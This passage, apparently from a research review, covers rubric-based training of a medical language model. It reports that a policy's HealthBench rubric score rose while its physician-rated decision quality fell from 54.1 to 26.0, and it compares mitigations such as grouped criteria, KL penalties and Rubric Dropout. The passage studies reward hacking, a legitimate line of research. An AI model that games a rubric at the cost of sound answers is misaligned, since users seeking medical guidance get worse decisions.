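That study trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics from the same collection that Yang and colleagues used. The policy's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, for whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Yang and colleagues' medical gold score uses HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, so it might not show this type of damage, with or without dropout.

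Giving more weight to critical criteria did not help in that study (25.3), and a KL penalty restored the physicians' score only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning. Grouping related criteria and giving credit only when a whole group was satisfied raised the score to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a single requirement with a failure condition raised it to 36.8, still well below the untrained model. The study mentions Rubric Dropout but does not test it. *RubricArmor* (2026) objects more generally that methods such as Rubric Dropout do not fix a rubric's defects, and proposes correcting the rubric before training. A developer could combine the two methods, since one changes the rubric and the other changes how training uses it.
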